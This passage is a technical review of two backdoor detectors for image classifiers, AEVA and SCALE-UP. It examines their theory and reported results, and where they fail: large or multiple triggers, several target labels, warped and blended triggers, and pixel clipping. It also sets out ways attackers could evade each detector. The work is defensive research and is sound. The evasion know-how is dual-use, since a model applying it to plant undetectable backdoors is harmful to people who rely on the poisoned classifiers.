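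The tests of AEVA used a poisoning rate of 10%, which is high, and they don't show how well it works at lower rates. In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) poisoned only 0.3% of CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger and still got an ASR of 100%. According to the lemmas behind AEVA, the perturbation concentrates on the trigger as the number of poisoned images grows. If this also holds for real networks, a lightly poisoned model would show a weaker spike even when its trigger works every time.

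### Large triggers and multiple triggers

The target label's peak shrinks as the trigger grows. Suppose the perturbation has a fixed total size and is spread evenly over only the trigger's pixels. Each pixel of a 4×4 patch then receives 1/16 of the total, and each pixel of a 14×14 patch receives 1/196, so the peak is about 12 times lower. The clean labels' peaks don't change, so at some trigger size the target label no longer stands out from them.

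On Tiny ImageNet, Guo and colleagues trained 60 backdoored models for each trigger size, once with patches and once with watermarks. Detection accuracy fell as low as 71.7% as the triggers approached 14×14, and AEVA could not identify the target label for larger triggers. That limit is low, because a 14×14 patch covers only 4.8% of a 64×64 image.

Several triggers for the same label have a similar effect, because changes in several places then raise the probability of the target. Guo and colleagues put 4×4 squares at different positions in Tiny ImageNet images and trained the models to give the same label for each square. AEVA classified 81.7% of the models correctly with two triggers and 48.3% with three.

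Guo and colleagues improved detection by replacing the largest value in each map with the sum of the five largest. Accuracy rose to 93.3% for models with two triggers and 88.3% for models with three, with no loss on clean models. This probably works because the estimated gradient is noisy. A clean label can produce one high value by accident, but a real trigger raises dozens of values at once, so five high values are better evidence than one. It is less clear that a defender should always use the sum, because they introduced it after seeing the failures and report it only for models with two or three triggers, not for the usual case of one.

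### Several target labels

AEVA's outlier test relies on most labels being clean, so extra target labels weaken it. In CIFAR-10 models with a separate 2×2 trigger for each target, AEVA's detection accuracy fell to 78.3% as the number of targets approached three, and it became ineffective with more than three.

Guo and colleagues attribute AEVA's failure on models with several target labels to the outlier test, but that is only part of the explanation. For example, if a ten-label model has nine clean labels that score 60, 62, 64 and so on up to 76, and one target that scores 100, the median is 69 and the MAD is 5. The target's index is 31 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 4.2, just above the threshold of 4. If the attacker also turns the labels that scored 74 and 76 into targets, and all three targets score 100, the median is still 69, but the MAD rises to 6 and the index drops to 3.5, so AEVA flags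 none of them.

If three targets each scored 140, however, each would have an index of about 8, and AEVA would flag them all. Strong spikes remain detectable until about half the labels are targets. With five targets at 140 and five clean labels between 60 and 68, the median lies halfway between the two groups and every index is below 1. So the outlier test alone explains a failure at three targets only if the spikes are weak, which is plausible for some models.

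The scoring rule also accounts for some of the decline, because AEVA is counted as correct only if it flags every target. If it flags each of three targets independently with probability 0.92, it flags all three with probability 0.78, even if the median and the MAD are not distorted.

### Are these attacks easy to notice?

Guo and colleagues reply that evading AEVA in these ways exposes the attack, because it makes the model less accurate or the trigger visible.

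Their argument is strongest for attacks with many targets on a data set with many labels. On Tiny ImageNet, models with more than 14 targets lost about three percentage points of accuracy on clean images, and 14 targets out of 200 are far too few to distort the median. On CIFAR-10, they accept that three or four targets are enough to distort it, so the argument doesn't help there. The argument also assumes that each target has a separate trigger. In an all-to-all attack, one trigger sends each class to a different label, for example dogs to "horse" and horses to "ship". The network has to learn only one trigger, and every label can be a target.

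The same reply is weaker when a backdoor uses several triggers for one label. Four or more triggers lower accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by at least 3.7 points, but three are enough to make the standard version of AEVA fail on half the models. A customer also can't notice a loss of three or four points without knowing how accurate a clean version of the model would have been. The clean Tiny ImageNet models had accuracies of about 60% and up, so an accuracy of 57% wouldn't suggest that something is wrong.

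A large opaque patch exposes an attack only if someone looks at the images and finds the patch strange. Chen, Liu and colleagues used sunglasses as a trigger, which cover well over a twentieth of a cropped face but are ordinary things to wear. Many classifiers also process images that no person ever sees.

For large triggers that are too faint to see, Guo and colleagues offer an argument and an experiment. Let a be the opacity of a watermark t. For small a, the probability of the target label changes roughly in proportion to the size of the step:

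probability with the trigger ≈ probability without it + a · (t − x) · gradient

If a is small and the label still flips, the gradient must be large. They conclude that every clean image lies close to the boundary of the target class, so a little random noise will push it across. Anyone could then expose the backdoor by adding noise to clean images.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the backdoor triggers were watermarks of 10% opacity, and clean images were given noise of magnitude 0.025 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The backdoored model assigned the target label to 67.8% of these noisy images when its trigger covered the whole image, 6.42% when the trigger was 16×16, and 1.41% when it was 4×4. A model without a backdoor assigned that label to 0.2%.

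The experiment is better evidence than the argument, because a large gradient in one direction doesn't make a network sensitive to noise. If the values of the image and the watermark are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the watermark moves a 32×32 colour image a distance of about 2.3. Noise that varies between −0.025 and 0.025 moves the image by about 0.8 in total, but typically only 0.014 along the watermark's direction. That is less than 1% of the distance the watermark moves it, so a network that responded only to the watermark would hardly react to the noise.

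The trained networks did react, so they must have learned something broader. Guo and colleagues chose the watermarks at random. If these looked like noise, the networks may have learned to treat any speckle as the trigger, and a cartoon watermark might not have this effect. An attacker can also remove this weakness by adding noisy images with their correct labels to the training set. Nguyen and Tran did much the same for WaNet by adding correctly labeled images with a warp other than the trigger.

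A 16×16 watermark covers a quarter of the image, which is probably too large for AEVA to detect. Noise exposes it on only about one image in 16, but a defender who runs the noise test on several hundred images would still see that nearly all the errors go to one label. The noise test takes one query per image, so running it alongside AEVA adds few queries.

### Warped and image-specific triggers

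Neither part of the reply applies to WaNet, because people often overlook its warp and its training teaches the network to ignore similar changes. IAD's training likewise teaches the network to ignore triggers made for other images. Guo and colleagues tested neither attack. They excluded triggers that restyle the whole picture from their threat model, arguing that restyling is conspicuous and hard to do in front of a camera, but the first reason doesn't apply to WaNet.

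Popovic and colleagues compared AEVA with their own detector, DeBackdoor, in a paper at USENIX Security in August 2025. On WaNet models trained on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and handwritten digits, AEVA's AUROC was close to the 0.5 of a random guess, while DeBackdoor reached 1.00 on all three. This is expected from the way AEVA works, because WaNet's warp has no fixed set of pixels on which a perturbation could concentrate.

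AEVA did better on LIRA, an attack in which a neural network generates a different faint noise pattern for each image. Popovic and colleagues found that LIRA models also respond to fixed patterns that work on any image, apparently as a by-product of training. AEVA's ability to detect image-specific triggers may therefore depend on whether training also makes the model respond to fixed patterns. IAD's training discourages this, so AEVA should be less able to detect it.

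AEVA did better against two other recent attacks. MMS-BD uses small patches whose position decides which of several models misclassifies the image, and AEVA detects it, as expected for a small patch and one target per model. The c-BaN attack uses a network to generate many patches, places them at random positions and assigns them to different targets. Popovic and colleagues' baseline detectors, including AEVA, tended to do better as the number of triggers grew. The drop to 48.3% for three triggers seems to contradict this, partly because the two papers count success differently. Popovic and colleagues ask only whether the model has a backdoor, so detecting one of several targets is enough, whereas Guo and colleagues require exactly the right labels. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since having many targets should also raise the MAD.

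DeBackdoor also beat AEVA on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition with patch and blended triggers. Some patches there cover 10×10 pixels of a 28×28 digit image, or 13%, well above the 4.8% at which AEVA failed on Tiny ImageNet. Huang and colleagues expect AEVA to struggle with larger triggers because it relies on peaks in the adversarial perturbation.

Some of DeBackdoor's lead over AEVA comes from having more information. DeBackdoor uses the probability of each label, and its AUROC dropped sharply when Popovic and colleagues made its search objective behave more like a bare label. For WaNet, it also searches specifically for warps, using the grid sizes from the original attack. Popovic and colleagues' explanation of why AEVA fails is less reliable than their measurement. AEVA looks for unusually high peaks, but they describe it as reconstructing a trigger for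 each label and looking for an unusually small one, which is how Neural Cleanse works. Even with these caveats, AEVA's own score on WaNet is no better than chance.

A source-specific backdoor, which works only on images of one class, should also be hard for AEVA to detect. If the trigger makes the classifier label dogs as aeroplanes, only the dog images should produce high peaks for the label "aeroplane". The source class contributes just one of the nine terms in the sum on CIFAR-10, and one of 199 on Tiny ImageNet. Popovic and colleagues note that AEVA assumes a trigger that works on every class.

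## How does SCALE-UP recognise a poisoned input by brightening it?

SCALE-UP tests a single image. If the image is poisoned, it already contains the trigger, so SCALE-UP doesn't have to search for one as AEVA does. It brightens the image by multiplying all the pixel values by each of several factors, and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. If the label rarely changes, SCALE-UP flags the image as poisoned. The test takes six queries, far fewer than an AEVA scan.

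### From a brighter trigger to a brighter image

The idea comes from Li and colleagues' finding that dimming a patch weakens the attack while brightening it does not. Their patch was black and grey, with the grey at 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. They changed the grey value only in the test images, after training.

A defender can't brighten the trigger alone without knowing where it is, so Guo and colleagues brightened the whole image. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 with two triggers: a 4×4 patch of random pixel values and the invisible, image-specific noise of ISSBA. They multiplied the pixel values of test images by increasing factors and recorded the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the label it had predicted for the original image. In the backdoored models, average confidence fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for poisoned ones. In a model without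 a backdoor, it fell for both.

The clean model serves as a control. If a patch alone made predictions more stable under brightening, patched images would have shown the same stability on the clean model. They did not, so the stability must come from what the backdoored model has learned about the trigger.

In their conference slides, Guo and colleagues suggest that networks respond more linearly to triggers than to ordinary features. In a linear classifier, one label's lead over another is a·x + b, where x is the image's pixel values and b is a constant. Tripling the pixel values triples a·x but leaves b unchanged. If "aeroplane" leads "dog" by 4 − 1 = 3 on a poisoned image, tripling raises the lead to 12 − 1 = 11. But if "dog" leads on a clean image only because of b, by −1 + 2 = 1, the lead becomes −3 + 2 = −1 and the label flips.

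However, linearity alone doesn't distinguish a trigger from ordinary image content, such as a dog. A linear classifier would also keep the label of a brightened clean image if the image's content supports that label. Even a deep network such as a ResNet would keep its label under brightening if it had no constant terms and pixels had no maximum brightness, because multiplying the input would multiply every score by the same factor. The label changes on clean images must therefore come from the constant terms and the brightness limit, and the slides don't explain why these should affect poisoned images less.

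### Counting unchanged labels

A defender who sees only labels can't measure confidence, so SCALE-UP uses the scaled prediction consistency (SPC) instead:

SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which n · x gets the same label as x) / (number of factors)

SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values by a set of factors, for example 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so it clips any product above 1 to 1. A pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.6 at factor 3 and reaches the maximum at factor 5, while a black pixel stays black. If an image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two thirds of them reach the maximum at factor 3 and 91% at factor 11, which leaves the picture mostly white with a few dark marks.

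Suppose a model labels an image "aeroplane" and keeps that label when the image is brightened by factors of 3, 5, 7 and 9, but changes it to "bird" at factor 11. Four of the five labels are unchanged, so the SPC is 4/5 = 0.8. SCALE-UP flags the image if its SPC exceeds a threshold T chosen by the defender. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), for example, uses T = 0.5, which with five factors means flagging any image that keeps its label at three or more of them.

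With five factors, the score can take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Thresholds from 0.4 up to just below 0.6, for example, all give the same verdicts, so the defender can't fine-tune the false positive rate. If 15% of clean images keep their label at all five factors, the false positive rate can't go below 15% unless the defender sets the threshold to 1, which flags nothing.

Using more scaling factors makes the score finer-grained. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, use every whole number from 2 to 12, which allows twelve scores. In their tests with a BadNets trigger, the scores still varied widely among both clean and poisoned images. Guo and colleagues found that detection on Tiny ImageNet improved as n grew and was usually best from n = 11 onward. However, they use n for both the factor and the number of factors, so it isn't clear which they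 varied.

Counting labels also loses information about confidence. A drop in the original label's probability from 0.99 to 0.55 leaves the SPC unchanged, whereas a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 can lower it. The defender still has to choose the threshold T, and without clean images they can't measure how many false alarms a given value would cause.

### Correcting for classes that are naturally stable

Clean images of some classes keep their labels under brightening much more often than those of other classes. A second version of SCALE-UP is meant to correct for this using a few clean images of every class. The defender computes the SPC of each clean image, and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores in each class. The defender then adjusts a new image's score using the μ and σ of its predicted label.

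Guo and colleagues assume 100 clean images per class, the number at which performance levelled off on Tiny ImageNet. With 200 classes, that is 20,000 images and, at six queries each, 120,000 queries. The defender has to run these queries only once per model.

The standard way to make such an adjustment is

(SPC(x) − μ) / σ

which measures how many standard deviations an image lies above the average for its class. The SCALE-UP paper instead prints

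SPC(x) − μ/σ

and the difference is large. Suppose frogs have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while ships have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Under the standard formula, an SPC of 0.8 becomes 6 for an image labelled "frog" and 0.67 for one labelled "ship". Under the printed formula it becomes 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 for both, even though ships are three times as stable as frogs.

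This may be a misprint. The paper's formula for σ clearly contains one, because it subtracts the mean score from the image itself instead of from the image's score. But Guo and colleagues add that they automatically balance the two terms of the adjustment to the same level. The printed formula would need this because μ/σ can be far larger than 1, while the standard formula wouldn't, since SPC and μ are already on the same scale. They don't explain how the balancing works, so the formula alone isn't enough to reproduce this version of the detector.

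Whichever formula is right, the correction can't separate poisoned images from clean images of the target class, because both have the same predicted label and so are standardised with the same μ and σ. Suppose the target is "aeroplane", and of 100 clean aeroplanes 94 have an SPC of 1 and six have an SPC of 0. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24. A poisoned image with an SPC of 1 gets a standardised score of 0.25, the same as the 94 clean aeroplanes. A clean frog with an SPC of 0.4 gets a score of 2, so it now looks more suspicious than the poisoned image.

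The target class seems unusually stable. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the version with clean images on backdoored CIFAR-10 models. With a BadNets trigger, it flagged 72.7% of clean images from the target class and 29.0% of those from other classes. With ISSBA, the figures were 93.9% and 20.7%. The gap was also wide for the other five attacks.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the correction raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.928 to 0.933, and even that gain may not carry over to an ordinary attack. For the tests with clean images, they planted weaker backdoors for labels other than the main target, so that the models would respond to noisy images as clean models do. This probably made the target label stand out less, which would favour a correction that compares labels.

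### What Theorem 1 proves

Guo and colleagues support the test with a theorem about a kernel classifier of the kind used in AEVA's Lemma 3. The probability of the target label is again a weighted average over the training images, and the weights are similarities of the form

similarity = exp(−2γ · d²)

where d is the distance between two images and γ is a positive constant. Suppose the training set contains N_b clean images, divided evenly among the classes, and N_p poisoned ones. Theorem 1 asserts that as N_p approaches N_b, the classifier gives the target label to n · x′ for every poisoned image x′ and every factor n ≥ 1.

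The proof pairs each clean training image with its poisoned copy. Let P be the total similarity of n · x′ to the poisoned images and B its total similarity to the clean ones. The probability of the target label is at least P / (P + B), so the target label is the most probable whenever P is greater than B. The two images in a pair differ only in the patch area, so that area alone determines which one is closer to n · x′.

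Take one trigger pixel of brightness t, and call the same pixel in a clean training image c. Brightening turns the trigger pixel into nt. Its squared distance from c, minus its squared distance from t, is

(nt − c)² − (nt − t)² = (t − c)² + 2(n − 1) · (t − c) · t

If this margin is positive, the brightened pixel is closer to the trigger than to the clean image. The first term on the right is never negative. Guo and colleagues assume that the second averages to about zero, which leaves a positive margin and completes the proof.

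The zero-mean assumption is harmless for some triggers. For a white patch, t = 1 and the second term can't be negative, while for a black patch it is exactly zero. But for a dark grey patch it can reverse the result. Suppose t = 0.25 and the clean pixels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At factor 3 the trigger pixel becomes 0.75. Its squared distance from 0.25 is 0.25, but its average squared distance from the clean pixels is only 0.146. The brightened trigger now resembles ordinary picture content more than it resembles itself, and the proof no longer works. (The target label may still win, because the clean images divide their similarity among several classes.)

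The theory assumes equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, which would mean that the attacker had poisoned half the training set, but the share in the experiments was only 5 to 10%. At 5%, there are 19 clean images for every poisoned one, so the argument can still work if n · x′ is on average more than 19 times as similar to a poisoned image as to a clean one. Similarity falls exponentially with squared distance, so a conspicuous patch could easily meet that condition, though a faint trigger might not.

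The theorem also ignores clipping, which is a bigger problem. In the theorem, a pixel of 0.5 multiplied by 11 becomes 5.5, but SCALE-UP clips it to 1. If the trigger is a patch of random values like the one Guo and colleagues used, and both trigger and clean pixels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average margin per pixel value without clipping is n/6 at factor n. It grows from 0.17 at factor 1 to 1.83 at factor 11. With clipping, it shrinks to 0.13 at factor 3 and 0.04 at factor 11. So the theorem implies that brightening makes the target label more secure, although the actual procedure makes it less secure in the same classifier.

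Theorem 1 also covers only poisoned images, although a detector needs clean images to behave differently. The same classifier suggests what happens to them. If the trigger is a white corner patch, a clean frog image with a corner brightness of 0.5 gets a white corner at factor 3. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned training images, the classifier then labels the frog "aeroplane", as if it carried the trigger. The frog's SPC drops, which helps detection. But a clean aeroplane keeps its label for the same reason and looks poisoned. This would produce the false alarms that Hou and colleagues measured, although white corners can't be the whole explanation, since one of their attacks uses a rotation of the image as its trigger.

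The proof treats the pixels inside and outside the trigger separately, which works only for a solid patch, so it does not cover WaNet's warping or ISSBA's image-specific noise.

### Replacing the brightening with noise

SCALE-UP works better with brightening than with random noise, which suggests that poisoned images don't simply keep their labels under any disturbance that damages the rest of the picture. When Guo and colleagues replaced the multiplication with random noise of increasing strength and left the rest of the method unchanged, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.928 to 0.724.

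The average combines very different results for different attacks. On the BadNets patch, noise achieved an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.971 for brightening. Noise did marginally better than brightening on a patch trained to withstand flips and shifts, at 0.976 against 0.969, and it also beat brightening on BadNets on Tiny ImageNet. A solid patch evidently remains recognisable under many disturbances that obscure the image's main subject. But noise scored only 0.497 on WaNet and 0.421 on ISSBA, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while brightening scored above 0.9 on both.

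The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the noise-based detector. The SCALE-UP paper doesn't state how strong the noise was, and a badly chosen strength would make any such detector perform poorly. Guo and colleagues also report that for their ablation studies, which probably include this one, they trained the backdoored models to respond to noise as clean models do. Without this training, WaNet and ISSBA make CIFAR-10 models unusually sensitive to noisy images, which a noise-based detector might have exploited.

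Still, brightening helps with triggers that cover the whole image. Guo and colleagues have no theoretical explanation, but they suspect that the features of such triggers are fragile. Brightening might spare them because it magnifies a faint trigger together with the picture. If ISSBA changes a pixel from 0.20 to 0.22, multiplying by 3 increases the difference from 0.02 to 0.06, whereas adding noise leaves the difference at 0.02 and obscures it. However, clipping erases the difference wherever the picture is bright. At factor 11, the difference survives only in pixels darker than 0.09, so it is surprising that these triggers still work.

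The trigger may also not need to survive brightening. If a backdoored model gives the target label to almost any very bright image, poisoned images would keep their label even after the trigger has disappeared, while clean images from other classes would lose theirs. SCALE-UP would then be detecting the model's tendency to give strange images the target label. This fits the 93.9% false positive rate for clean target-class images under ISSBA, because those images would keep their label too. Hou and colleagues also found that enlarging weights inside a backdoored network often sends nearly all clean images to the target label. Recording the labels that brightened clean images receive would show whether brightening does the same.

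## How well does SCALE-UP work, and on which inputs does it fail?

SCALE-UP detects solid patches and some invisible triggers well. It does badly on blended triggers, and studies disagree about how well it detects warped images. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flags roughly a fifth to a third of clean images.

### The original tests

Guo and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Three use a patch as the trigger: BadNets, the label-consistent attack, and a physical attack trained to withstand flips and shifts. The other three are WaNet, ISSBA and TUAP. TUAP is also label-consistent, but its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, optimised to push images towards the target label. They aimed for an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 98%, and the lowest they list is 97.2%.

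Without using any clean images, SCALE-UP averaged an AUROC of 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet. The best of four other detectors averaged 0.802 and 0.799. SCALE-UP's lead came mainly from the WaNet and ISSBA attacks, on which most of the other detectors did no better than guessing. On the BadNets patch attack, STRIP, which needs the model's probabilities, scored slightly higher than SCALE-UP (0.989 against 0.971 on CIFAR-10). SCALE-UP's weakest results were on the TUAP attack, at 0.816 on CIFAR-10 and 0.763 on Tiny ImageNet.

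The test added about 5% to the time per image, assuming the defender sends the original and all its brightened copies to the model together so that a graphics card can process them in parallel. The model still does six times the work, and a service that charges per query would charge for six queries per image.

SCALE-UP did less well on VGG-19, an older image network. Its average AUROC on Tiny ImageNet fell from 0.905 to 0.868. Most of the drop came from the ISSBA attack, where AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.767. AUROC on BadNets stayed at 0.936.

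SCALE-UP still detected attacks that used larger triggers or more target labels. Its AUROC stayed above 0.93 for larger patches on Tiny ImageNet and was at least 0.883 on CIFAR-10 when every label was a target. The CIFAR-10 result makes sense because SCALE-UP tests each input separately. It checks only whether an image keeps its predicted label as its pixel values are scaled up, so the target label doesn't have to stand out from the others.

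Guo and colleagues also report good results on source-specific backdoors, but this evidence is weaker. Their AUROCs without clean images, 0.971 and 0.936, match those for the ordinary BadNets attack to three decimals, which would be an odd coincidence if the models were different. On TaCT, another source-specific attack, Hou and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.614. TaCT's backdoor depends on both the trigger and the source class, so brightening the image can break the attack by making the source class unrecognisable.

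### What other researchers measured

Hou and colleagues ran SCALE-UP on ResNet-18, using the version that uses clean images to correct for class differences. Pal and colleagues also used ResNet-18 but looked for poisoned images in the training set. The table compares AUROCs on CIFAR-10. The original figures are for SCALE-UP without clean images.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Pal and colleagues |
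|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.832 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Physical attack | 0.969 | 0.969 | – |
| TUAP | 0.816 | – | 0.813 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 | – |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Blended trigger | – | 0.644 | 0.503 |
| IAD | – | 0.967 | – |

On four of the five attacks they share, Hou and colleagues came within 0.01 of the original result. This makes it unlikely that they ran SCALE-UP incorrectly, and it makes the gap of 0.25 on WaNet more striking. (They print an average of 0.731 for CIFAR-10, but their seven results, which include 0.959 for an attack that rotates the image, average 0.874.)

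SCALE-UP fails most clearly on the blended trigger. Guo and colleagues left it out of their six attacks, although it is one of the oldest. On subsets of ImageNet with 200 classes, Hou and colleagues measured 0.531 and Pal and colleagues 0.632. At a threshold of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues found that SCALE-UP flagged 12.7% of the images with a blended trigger and 18.3% of the clean ones, so a flagged image was less likely to have the trigger than an unflagged one.

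SCALE-UP's results on WaNet are harder to interpret because they seem to depend on the data set. On Tiny ImageNet, Guo and colleagues measured 0.943, Pal and colleagues 0.991, and Huang and colleagues, in *Prompting the Unseen*, 1.000. The perfect score is somewhat suspect because Huang and colleagues' table lists the same SCALE-UP figure for WaNet as for another attack, BPP, on both architectures tested. On the ImageNet subset, Hou and colleagues report only 0.563, but this may be a copying error, since their table lists exactly the same AUROC and second accuracy measure for STRIP on this attack. The firmest evidence against SCALE-UP on WaNet therefore comes from CIFAR-10.

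Some results are well below 0.5, so brightening changed the labels of poisoned images more often than those of clean ones. Hou and colleagues measured 0.322 for IAD on the ImageNet subset, compared with 0.967 on CIFAR-10. A brightened image may no longer match the trigger that IAD made for it, but it is unclear why this would matter only for the larger images. Pal and colleagues found 0.352 for DFST, whose trigger is a change in the image's style, and 0.331 for a blended attack designed to evade detection with only 0.3% poisoning. Reversing the detection rule wouldn't fix this, because the reversed rule would miss patch triggers.

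### Did the way the models were trained cause the difference?

Weak backdoors don't explain the results of Hou and colleagues. Their attacks on CIFAR-10 had ASRs between 96.6% and 100%, and WaNet's was 99.7%.

Guo and colleagues trained their networks without data augmentation, except for the physical attack, while Hou and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the training images. A network trained on flipped and cropped images has to recognise the trigger in more varied forms, so it may rely on different features of the trigger. But Pal and colleagues also trained without augmentation and still got only 0.726 on WaNet, and the results for BadNets and ISSBA were almost the same with or without flips and crops.

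A second difference may be WaNet's "noise mode", in which Nguyen and Tran add training images with the wrong warp and the right label. Hou and colleagues used this mode, and they suggest it explains why a detector by Pal and colleagues, which also relies on brightening, did worse on WaNet in Hou's tests than in Pal's original ones. This explanation is plausible for SCALE-UP too, because a network that responds only to the exact warp needs fine detail, and brightening removes much of it.

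Noise mode can't be the whole explanation either, since Hou and colleagues understand that Pal and colleagues used WaNet without it. Pal and colleagues tested images the network had been trained on, which may be a separate cause of the 0.726. A network's predictions on such images may change less when pixel values are scaled up, which would make the clean ones look poisoned.

SCALE-UP's results may also depend more on chance than the tables suggest. Pal and colleagues trained three networks per attack. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP caught an average of 56.9% of poisoned images at a threshold of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 29.6 percentage points between networks. The same attack and training procedure can evidently produce one network on which SCALE-UP works and another on which it mostly fails. Guo and colleagues give one figure per attack, with no measure of spread, as do Hou and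 colleagues.

None of these studies changed one training choice at a time. Training WaNet several times each with and without augmentation, and with and without noise mode, would probably answer the question.

The poisoning rate also matters, but not in the way Theorem 1 suggests. Hou and colleagues found that for WaNet on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 0.766 at 4% poisoning to 0.672 at 10%, even though the attack became slightly more successful.

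Guo and colleagues warn that SCALE-UP may perform much worse when the ASR is low, because the test needs a network that has overfitted the trigger. In their BadNets experiment with 0.4% poisoning, the ASR was below 70%, but the AUROC was still above 0.95 for the poisoned images that fooled the model and above 0.8 for all poisoned images. The first figure matters more to a defender, since an image that carries a trigger but gets its correct label does no harm. SCALE-UP did much worse on WaNet with 1% poisoning, where the ASR was 28.6% and the AUROC was 0.467 even when Hou and colleagues counted only the successful images.

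An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can also lower its AUROC on BadNets to 0.467, although small random noise then disrupts the backdoor.

### How the brightness limit hides triggers

Hou and colleagues blame many of SCALE-UP's errors on clipping. Multiplying pixel values by 3 turns every value above 85 into 255, the maximum, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 23. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also blame clipping for missed triggers.

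Take a white patch, with a value of 255, on a grey sky with a value of 120. At factor 3 the sky is white too and the patch has disappeared. On dark grass with a value of 30, the patch lasts longer:

| Factor | Patch | Grass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 30 | 225 |
| 3 | 255 | 90 | 165 |
| 5 | 255 | 150 | 105 |
| 7 | 255 | 210 | 45 |
| 9 | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| 11 | 255 | 255 | 0 |

If the network predicts the target label only when the patch is visible, this image keeps its label at three of the five factors and scores 0.6. With the same patch on the sky, it scores 0. The verdict then depends on the background, although the attack works equally well on both.

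Black parts of a trigger, by contrast, stay black while everything around them turns white, so brightening makes them easier to see. The BadNets trigger that Hou and colleagues used was a 3×3 grid of black and white squares, which may help to explain SCALE-UP's AUROC of 0.962 on that attack. A plain white square could be harder to detect.

Clipping also causes much of SCALE-UP's difficulty with blended triggers. Suppose a trigger with 20% opacity covers two neighbouring pixels that both have an original value of 120. Where the trigger is white, the blended value is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 255 = 147, and where it is black, the value is 96. Multiplying by 3 takes both values above 255, so both are clipped to 255 and the pattern disappears. The pattern survives only in dark parts of the image. If the original value is 10, the blended values are 59 and 8, which become 177 and 24 when multiplied by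 3. Pal and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image in which a blended trigger has almost vanished by factor 7, and the network no longer predicts the target label.

But Guo et al. and Hou et al. both measured about 0.94 for SCALE-UP against ISSBA on CIFAR-10. By the same argument, SCALE-UP should have failed there, because ISSBA's trigger is also faint and covers the whole image. Networks backdoored with ISSBA may give the target label to any very bright image, and networks with a blended trigger may do so less often.

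SCALE-UP can wrongly flag clean images that keep their labels when brightened. Multiplication doesn't change a picture made up only of pure black and pure white, so every copy gets the same label, the SPC is 1, and SCALE-UP flags the image at any threshold below 1. Photographs are rarely that extreme, but a dark object on a light background comes close. Pal and colleagues found that clean images often kept their labels because the main object was dark and its shape survived. For example, brightening a photograph of a black bird against a pale sky would turn the sky white but leave the bird black.

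This may partly explain another limit that Guo and colleagues admit, that SCALE-UP can fail on simple data sets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They suspect that networks overfit the clean images in these sets, so that clean images keep their labels as consistently as poisoned ones when brightened. A simpler explanation for MNIST is that its images are white digits on a black background, with some grey at the edges of the strokes, so brightening does little more than thicken the digit. The traffic signs are colour photographs, so overfitting is the more likely cause there. Hou and colleagues also blame overfitting for the extra false alarms that their detector, IBD-PSC, raised on GTSRB.

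### False alarms and the target class

A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues found that SCALE-UP flagged 19% to 29% of clean images from non-target classes and 54% to 94% of clean images from the target class. For BadNets, where the AUROC was 0.962, the two rates were 29.0% and 72.7%. If all ten classes are equally common, the overall false positive rate is (9 × 29.0 + 72.7) / 10, or about 33%.

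The rates were lower in Pal and colleagues' tests, at 18% to 19% on CIFAR-10, about 15% on the ImageNet subset and 4% to 7% on Tiny ImageNet. They used a threshold of 0.5, and a different threshold would change the balance between false alarms and missed attacks.

A tendency to give very bright images the target label would also explain why clean images from the target class are most often mistaken for poisoned ones. Suppose the target label is "aeroplane", and a backdoored network gives it to 60% of brightened images and labels the other 40% correctly. A clean image of a frog then keeps its label 40% of the time. A clean image of an aeroplane keeps its label every time, because the target label is also the correct one. Only the aeroplane therefore looks poisoned, even though the network responds to brightening in the same way for both images.

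Part of the effect may be unrelated to the backdoor. The target in all these tests was CIFAR-10's first class, aeroplanes. Aeroplane photographs often show a dark shape against a bright sky, so they may keep their labels when brightened in any network. Hou and colleagues don't report the same rate for a clean network, which would show how large this part is. The backdoor must still matter a good deal, because the rate for this class ranged from 54% with a blended trigger to 94% with ISSBA.

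These errors are most common on clean images from the backdoor's target class. For example, if a face recogniser at an office door has a backdoor that identifies anyone wearing certain glasses as a particular manager, SCALE-UP will wrongly turn away the real manager more often than anyone else.

Huang and colleagues also ran SCALE-UP on clean models, using images with and without triggers. Its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.51, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 on backdoored models. A trigger does nothing in a clean model, so there is no attack to find and an AUROC near 0.5 is not a failure. But SCALE-UP still rejects legitimate images on clean models, so Huang and colleagues recommend checking the model first and testing individual inputs only if that check finds a backdoor.

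### Newer networks, uneven data and other kinds of input

Most of these tests used convolutional networks such as ResNet. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SCALE-UP against three attacks that used optimised patches on vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate to one another.

| Attack | Network | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | AUROC |
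|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT | 88.7% | 30.7% | 0.81 |
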